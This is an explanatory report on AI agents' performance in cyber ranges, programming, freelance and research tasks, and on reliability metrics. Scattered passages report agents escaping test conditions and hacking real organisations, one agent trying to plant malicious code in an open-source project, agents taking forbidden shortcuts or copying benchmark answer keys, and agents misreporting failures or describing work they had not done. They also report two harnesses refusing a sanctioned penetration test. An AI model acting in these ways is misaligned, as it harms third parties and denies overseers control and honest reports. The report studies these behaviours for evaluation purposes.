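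Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with a typical $60 for a professional. The agents could also examine several machines at once, with up to eight helpers working in parallel. But they had trouble with programs that require a graphical window, as did the agent in the campus competition that had no display.

### One model in five harnesses

GPT-5's rank on the university network depended heavily on its harness. It outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in Codex, and none when it ran in CyAgent, the agent that came with *Cybench*. Two other specialised systems running the same model found nothing.

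| Harness | Model | Valid findings | Score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 0 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | None (refused) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | None (refused) | 0 | 0 |

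Early stopping probably explains part of the difference. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. But with GPT-5, ARTEMIS found only two more valid weaknesses in ten hours than Codex did in its short run. Restarting Codex with a list of what it had already found might have closed some of the gap.

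Incalmo failed for a different reason. Its tools had worked well on Singer and colleagues' simulated networks but stalled while exploring this network. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the system's rigid set of tasks. The failure illustrates the risk that dependable tools may not fit an unfamiliar network, though a single failed run doesn't show how easily engineers could have adapted them.

ARTEMIS made almost no difference on short security puzzles. With GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of the puzzles in *Cybench*, and CyAgent solved 45.9%. That is probably a difference of one puzzle, since the percentages match 18 and 17 out of 37. Lin and colleagues argue that ARTEMIS helps a model organise long work on a large network, with many possible targets and no fixed end, but doesn't add security knowledge.

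The gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the strength of the models, but the better version also rotated between five supervising models, which may have helped it try more varied approaches. Luck could matter too. Most of the weaknesses the professionals found were each found by only one or two people, so a second run of the same agent might have found different ones and scored quite differently.

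All of these models date from 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra worked on Zero Energy for a median of 15 hours, so newer models can sustain much longer runs than Codex managed with GPT-5. That doesn't show whether they still produce so many false reports on a live network, because the agent only has to reach a goal on a range, not list every weakness accurately.

### Networks without defenders

AISI's ranges leave out the people who defend real networks. Even on Zero Energy, whose computers have automatic protection, nobody investigates an alert or disconnects the attacker's machine. An agent can therefore spend 15 hours on experiments that a security team might notice in the first hour.

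Unlike the simulations, the university network had real users and stricter monitoring on its more sensitive systems. But a member of the university's IT staff was watching for problems caused by the study, so the study didn't test whether an intruder could stay hidden.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the model is still weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100% at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, up from 85%. It scored only 52% at evasion, up from 51%. If an attack had to avoid detection three times, with an independent 52% chance each time, it would succeed about 14% of the time.

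Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the AISI result, because the targets differ. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, but it had switched off one of the operating system's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. Zero Energy also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The AI defenders that stopped Claude Opus 4.6 in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiment might not stop the much stronger Astra models. Researchers could test this by running Zero Energy with a human or AI security team and measuring how often the agents succeed and how much the defence disrupts normal work.

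Real networks can also be easier to attack than the simulation. Zero Energy had no old, neglected systems and no employees to make mistakes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also warns that the test doesn't show the models can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

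### Attacks with little human direction

Before April 2026, no model had completed even AISI's weakly defended range, which was good reason to think that long attacks needed a person to direct them. That no longer holds for networks like AISI's ranges, but it is still unclear whether attacks on networks with active defenders need human direction. OpenAI assigns its highest cybersecurity risk level, "Critical", to models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

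Evidence from real operations is less precise. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a person who asks a chatbot for advice to an agent that chooses its own targets. Even the low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies with vague prompts started and steered the operation.

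The clearest cases of real attacks without human direction happened by accident. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (August 2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test conditions, reached the internet and hacked several organisations on their own. These incidents show that an unguided agent can hack at least some real systems, but not how often it would succeed against a chosen target.

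AISI had a similar incident in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' misuse filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 actions outside the agents' instructions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs reviewed across seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

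Agents also break the rules in ordinary security tests. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of AISI tests used forbidden shortcuts or workarounds, with rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Counting such runs as successes overstates how often the agent did the intended task. A person may therefore need to watch the agent on long unguided runs, even when it can reach the goal without help.

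## Software, research and freelance work

Success is easy to check in a cyber range, and an agent that writes software can run its code to see whether it works. But an agent that designs a logo or interprets an experiment usually gets no such feedback. Results from software, research and freelance work help show how much the security findings depend on easy checking.

### Twenty long programming tasks

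*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave command-line agents 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, or about two working days. Some tasks ask for a new program, and others ask the agent to add features, fix bugs or reorganise existing code. The researchers started with 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering, then dropped the ones that Codex already did well. The low scores are partly due to this selection.

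Each task has one set of tests that checks whether the agent met the new requirements and another that checks whether the program's existing functions still work. A run passes only if it passes every test in both sets. The step score gives partial credit for the new requirements.

Over three runs per task, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the highest pass rate, both reaching 16.7% in Claude Code. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 15% in Codex, and three open-weight models reached 5 to 7% in the OpenHands harness. Opus 4.6 averaged a step score of 51%, but 38% of its runs scored below 30%. Depending on the model, 12 to 30% of runs broke something that had worked before.

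The researchers read 50 failed runs and found few simple coding mistakes. The agents more often repeated a command that had just failed, changed the code when the fault was in the environment, or forgot an earlier constraint. These are much the same failures as in the security logs.

They then gave two of the models different kinds of help. In one mode, the agent saw the test results and tried again, for up to three rounds. In another, a person wrote a plan with the key steps but no code. In a third, the agent could ask a person for help up to three times, and the person explained what to do next but refused to write code.

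| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex: pass rate | GPT-5.3-Codex: minutes | Opus 4.6: pass rate | Opus 4.6: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Written plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Person on request | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and person | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

In the paper's table, test results alone added 25 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38 for Opus 4.6, although the abstract calls the gains from test results marginal. A plan and a person together did only 10 and 7 points better than test results alone. With 20 tasks and three runs each, the 7-point difference is four runs out of 60.

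The clearest advantage of a plan was speed. Agents with a plan did about as well as agents with test results and took less than half as long, though that apparently doesn't count the time a person spent writing the plan.

Test results are also a form of human help, because people wrote the tests. The same tests decided the final score, so the agent learned exactly what it would be graded on. A company that wants the same benefit has to write good tests first.

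Without help, Opus 4.6's runs that fell short of the new requirements had an average step score of 38%. With a plan, the average for such runs was at most 17%. The average probably fell because the plan helped the agent finish tasks it could already do in part, but did little for tasks it had barely started.

These agents often asked for help, unlike those in *ProSoftArena*. On average, they used more than two of their three requests per task, and slightly fewer when they also had a plan.

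### Freelance projects

Programming is a small part of the work that people do on computers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including work in animation, architecture, audio production, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with a written brief, the input files and the version that a professional delivered. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200.

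The agents worked from the brief and the files without human direction. Three people then compared each result with the professional's version and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that met this standard.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which amounted to six projects. Those six made up only 1.2% of the total price, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper work. All the agents together succeeded mainly in audio, images, report writing and simple web graphics. Their failures were often basic. Of their submissions, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

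Thirteen months later, the figure was 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of the model. Anthropic reported about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the projects were the same as before, Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of them with no human direction.

Fable 5.2 improved much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi singles out its gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, and lists many smaller gains. On a benchmark of legal work, for example, the best Claude score rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%.

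A client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still have to identify and reject more than half of the results. In the 2025 study, the judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare each result with a finished professional version, which a real client wouldn't have.

The judges' 94% agreement rate is also limited evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every submission failed, and judges who reject nearly everything will almost always agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves, which would make a score near 40% harder to measure precisely than one near 2%.

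The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Freelancers often have to find out what the client wants, so the index may overstate how much freelance work an agent can do alone.

### Work at a research institute

Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, tested whether agents could do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The institute graded the results against criteria it would also apply to an employee.

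The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor.

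An agent that meets 65% of the criteria can still fail almost every task, because a usable result has to meet all of them. If a task has ten criteria and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per criterion, it meets all ten about 14% of the time. It would need about 93% per criterion to have an even chance of meeting all ten.

GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on AISI's Zero Energy network, where it could test whether each idea worked. At Epoch, the models often had to judge the quality of their own work, and Hong found that they relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

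In one of Epoch's examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A human researcher would probably have checked the settings first.

Agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one in one try. Staff now partly automate that step.

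### Research tasks at OpenAI

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%, but the rate varied widely by type of work. The figures come from OpenAI and from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
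| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

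An agent that monitors a training run compares measurements with what they should be and doesn't have to change anything. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and be fast as well as correct. These differences may explain much of the gap, although the serving tasks may also have been longer.

The rates depend on which tasks people delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers hand over. The models improved less than the figures suggest if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, but more if researchers started delegating harder tasks as the models got better.

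People still help with many of the tasks that agents complete. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* describes OpenAI's September report, which covered the previous six months. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, though some of these might have succeeded without it.

### Which tasks an agent can do alone

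Agents do best alone when they can check the answer and the instructions include everything that matters. It is also safer to leave them alone when someone can easily undo a mistake.

The LongCLI-Bench results show how much a reliable check can add. By contrast, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with no time limit and up to five restarts per problem. None of the 135 papers the agents produced met all the conditions set, Inc. Russia reports. About 114 failed an honesty check, in most cases because the agent described work it hadn't done.

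More time didn't help these agents, just as a bigger token budget didn't help in AISI's medical test. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, worked for a median of 1.3 hours. The exact counts are uncertain because GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and scientists agreed with its quality judgments only about two-thirds of the time.

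The programming and research figures also show that being able to check the work isn't enough to make agents reliable. OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of the serving-code tasks, even though engineers can test that code. Tests may confirm that the code gives the right output without showing whether it is fast enough in real use.

Clear instructions matter because agents often miss what a person would take for granted. In OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of work from 44 occupations, experts compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance. But the models did well mainly when the brief contained all the context, and less well in jobs that require working out what a client wants.

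Later models have the same weakness. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and outdated files. In one task, the agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

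The harness affected success on these tasks, as it did in security. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in the Pi harness and 38% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more, but the harness had a larger effect on stronger models.

An agent's failures are much less serious when they are easy to undo, though this doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed. If an agent breaks a program, a developer can usually restore the previous version in seconds. ShellBench's agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40% of attempts at one task, and getting money back from the wrong payee is much harder. Even among attempts that produced the right result, about 10% broke a safety requirement.

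In the database migration, an agent can safely practise the export on copies of the data. The engineer's list of tables is the specification, the record counts provide a check, and a bad copy can be deleted without harm. A mistake in the switch to the new database can't be discarded so easily, and the other safeguards may also be missing, so a person needs to approve the switch.

The same three conditions affect which results researchers publish. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to be able to mark them right or wrong. This may partly explain why METR's 27-hour time horizon is so much longer than the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete half the time.

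### Developers with and without AI

A person who uses an agent can do worse than a person working alone. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Most tasks took about an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected to be faster.

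METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, as tools such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. The study included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
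| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

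A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the study will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks. One of its estimates, 20%, uses assumptions chosen to favour AI, to see how much the missing data could matter.

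The two studies compare people alone with people who use AI, and LongCLI-Bench compares agents alone with agents that get help. None of the three tests people alone, agents alone and both together, so they can't show whether a person and an agent do better together than either would alone. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped create the Remote Labor Index, predicts that people and AI together will do best at first, but that using AI alone will eventually be more efficient (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

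A simple formula shows when it saves a person time to give a task to an agent. Suppose the person needs h hours to do the task alone, and d hours to instruct the agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the whole task. The person then spends an average of

d + (1 − p) × h

hours, which is less than h only if d is smaller than p × h.

At OpenAI's success rates, handing an agent a three-hour monitoring task saves time if instructing it and checking its work take less than about 2 hours and 20 minutes. For a three-hour task of writing serving code, the limit is 45 minutes. The limit is also lower for shorter tasks. If an agent succeeds half of the time on a 90-minute task, like many in METR's first study, the limit is 45 minutes.

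The formula assumes that the check finds every failure and that failed work is worthless. A partly finished program may save some time, but a mistake that gets past the check can cause much more trouble than starting again, often for someone else. In a survey by Stanford researchers and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, 40% of 1,150 US workers said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month. Jones reports that the recipients or a colleague then had to redo it.

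## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. If agent A always completes the same half of its tasks and agent B has an even chance on every task, both have a success rate of 50%. Over eight runs of each task, A's pass@8 (the share of tasks completed at least once) and pass^8 (the share completed every time) are both 50%, while B's are 99.6% and 0.4%.

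Real agents with similar success rates can differ in how consistent they are. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench covered 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. One model succeeded in 59% of its runs and another in 56%, but the first had the same result in all five runs on 17 tasks, and the second on only nine.

To estimate pass@k or pass^k, researchers need at least k runs of every task, and preferably more. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, although an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed five times in a row about a third of the time. The estimates become useful when researchers average them over many tasks.

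### τ-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to agent testing with τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer with a request. The agent has to handle the request using database functions and a written company policy. At the end, software checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The request is the same in every run, but the customer's wording varies, as it would with real customers.

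An agent can pass the check even if it breaks a rule. For example, the policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm a return, but an agent that processes the return without asking can still pass.

GPT-4o's success rate of about 61% on the retail tasks is now well below the best. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the retail, airline and telecom tasks. In March 2026 Sierra added harder banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at that point succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the best result was only about 40% even with the right documents supplied directly.

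| Model on the banking tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

By December, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%. Artificial Analysis publishes one success rate per model, so it isn't clear how consistent these newer models are.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, pass^4 more than doubled while pass^1 rose by less than half. Some of the gain may come from the search tools and reasoning settings, which also changed. Pass^4 also tends to rise faster than pass^1 whenever tasks become easier for an agent. A company needs to know its agent's pass^k, but that number can't show whether the agent has become more consistent in any way beyond succeeding more often.

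### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, their term for the average success rate. They based their four dimensions on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change.
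- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

Each dimension has between two and four metrics, and every score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
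| Consistency | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar measures, divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
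| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
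| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

Agent A would score 1 for outcome consistency and agent B would score 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs of a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, on that task. With only five runs, chance makes agents look a little more consistent than they are, so B would score 0.2 on average.

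The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Predictability uses only the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide rare disasters, such as those of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. They calculate safety as 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm).

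The outcome formula corrects an error in the first version of the paper. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's companion website, the original formula gave a task zero unless all its runs ended the same way. The old scores therefore equal the share of tasks with identical results across runs, which is how the March figures yield 17 and 9 tasks out of 26. The new formula gives partial credit, so the old and new scores can't be compared directly.

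### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models on the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, the test of general assistants. GAIA questions can require browsing the web, doing calculations and reading files.

The researchers ran every task five times under normal conditions. They also had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. In other runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

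Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. As of late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it didn't yet cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

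The dimensions improved unevenly:

- Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.
- Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions did more damage, especially on GAIA, where one model kept only 66% of its normal accuracy.
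- Newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate on average. On GAIA, however, they hadn't become better at telling which answers were wrong.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

The results for wording suggest that a company that tests an agent with one carefully written prompt may overestimate its reliability. In the database migration, an agent might succeed every time with the engineer's instructions and then fail when a colleague asks for the same thing in a hurried message.

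### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

Each of the three parts of the overall score is linked to accuracy in a different way, so a change in the overall score is hard to interpret.

Predictability is the measure most closely linked to accuracy. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Real agents were often overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and the Brier score was 0.96 across the 13 models in the March τ-bench results, and 0.77 on GAIA. An overconfident agent that succeeds more often will therefore look more predictable even if its judgement of its own work hasn't improved.

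Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as consistent, so a weak model can score as high as a strong one. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest model had an accuracy of 12.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same consistency as a model with an accuracy of 68.5%. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, called pass^2, equals accuracy minus (1 − consistency)/4. After correcting for the small number of runs, pass^2 is about 63.5% for the stronger model and 8% for the weaker one. If a run succeeds, the next run of the same task therefore succeeds about 93% of the time with the stronger model and 61% with the weaker one.

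A weak model can also become less consistent as it improves, since it starts to succeed sometimes on tasks it used to fail every time. At high accuracy, improvement makes an agent more consistent, because outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy. An agent with 80% accuracy could score as low as 0.36, while one with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81.

Many models already score close to 1 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Even the weakest model on the tracker scores 0.92, because it has little accuracy to lose.

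These links can make very different agents look equally reliable. Three models on the GAIA page have the same overall reliability, 0.82, with accuracies of 26%, 55% and 76%. The score may help a company compare how two capable agents fail, but it doesn't show whether either is capable enough for the job.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability and accuracy are the same for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point. This is a good reason to measure both, because agents as different as A and B can have the same accuracy. Separate metrics capture such differences much better than the overall score.

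### How strong is the finding?

The gap between gains in accuracy and reliability looks smaller when we compare how far each remains from perfect. Across both benchmarks, the tracker's weakest model has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable model has 74.6% and 0.87. The most reliable model's failure rate is 70% lower than the weakest model's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% lower. Reliability still lags by this comparison, but the rise from 0.69 to 0.87 is substantial.

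The flat results on GAIA are harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had plenty of room to improve. But two benchmarks aren't enough to establish a general rule, and each τ-bench task counts for almost four percentage points of the result. The study also limited each task to five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, so it provides little evidence about long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up.

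Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex. Those harnesses could give different results, since adding a planner and an evaluator made GPT-5 more consistent on the web security puzzles. The paper's safety scores depend on GPT-4o to judge the behaviour of newer models.

Another problem with GAIA is that agents can look up its answers. The Princeton team found that agents had gone straight to websites with copies of the answer key, and that a file the agents could open contained the correct answers. An agent that copies an answer gets credit for accuracy and may also look consistent. The team blocked both routes for the final version of the paper. It also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet, which would have looked perfectly consistent.

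The finding that reliability lags accuracy is probably right for the models and tasks in the study. It's less clear that reliability is improving slowly in a way that matters to users. Sierra's banking results suggest otherwise, although they measure success and consistency together.

### Time horizons at high success rates

Agents appear to be becoming dependable on increasingly long tasks, based on METR's time horizons. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons stays the same, both grow at the same rate. Under the half-life formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes a ten-minute task 89% of the time, and an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours does so 99.6% of the time.

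This is compatible with Princeton's results. Each agent still succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its own horizon, so agents can look as unreliable as before whenever researchers give them harder work. But a company whose tasks stay the same would see a large improvement.

In their essay on the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether they could be wrong that reliability is improving slowly. If their scores kept rising in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They reject this projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

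The half-life formula has the same pattern but is compatible with fast progress. To cut its failure rate on a fixed task by a factor of ten, an agent needs a time horizon about ten times as long. That takes about a year at the recent pace METR measured, one doubling every 3.6 months. If success instead falls off as it did for GPT-5, it takes about 15 months.

This projection goes well beyond the data, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR's figures also don't measure the other dimensions, such as whether an agent would cope with reworded instructions or recognise its own failures.

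### Predictability and supervision

An agent that signals when it is likely to fail needs much less supervision than one that fails without warning. This depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which tasks to check.

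Two models on the GAIA page show how much this matters. The most accurate model succeeded 79.2% of the time but scored only 0.57 for discrimination. Another succeeded 68.5% of the time and scored 0.80. Suppose each does 100 tasks, and a person reviews the 30 with the lowest confidence and catches every failure among them. If the confidence ratings of successes and failures each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the results would be roughly these:

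| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100 tasks | 21 | 32 |
| Failures the review catches | 8 | 19 |
| Failures that get through | 13 | 13 |

The less accurate model leaves the person with more failures to fix, but no more go unnoticed than with the more accurate model. If the person could review 50 tasks, fewer failures would go unnoticed with the less accurate model.

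Few agents are this good at judging their own work. On τ-bench, five of the 13 models in the March results scored below 0.5 for discrimination. In the final version of the paper, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could pick out their failures on that benchmark even modestly well. For most of the others, reviewing the least confident answers would have caught about as many failures as reviewing a random selection.

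The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing. These ratings can help a person decide which results to check, but they come too late to prevent a mistake such as refunding the wrong customer. To ask for help in time, an agent has to recognise trouble during the run, and these experiments didn't test whether agents can do that.

A company can also check for errors without relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. For example, it could run the migration three times on copies of the data and call an engineer if the results differ. This would catch an agent like B 75% of the time. It wouldn't catch an agent that swaps the day and month in every run, because all three copies would match.

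Scoring agents by their success rate can discourage the agents from asking for help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that an agent's behaviour should count as reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the decision to a person. An ordinary success rate counts this as a failure, the same as a confident wrong answer. But an agent that handed every task to a person would be useless, so the score also has to reflect how often an agent asks for help.

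Pan and colleagues also recommend specifying which actions need human confirmation and enforcing that requirement with controls the agent can't override. In the migration, the agent's confidence could determine how many of the copied tables an engineer inspects, but not whether the final switch needs approval.

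## Designing a fair test of the gap

Most published comparisons of agents with and without help change several things at once. The system with better tools often also has a newer model, and the agent with a human helper often gets extra attempts. A fairer test keeps the model, tasks and budget the same, and varies the tools and human direction separately. That takes four groups of runs: a raw shell and structured tools, each with and without human direction.

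### Four arms

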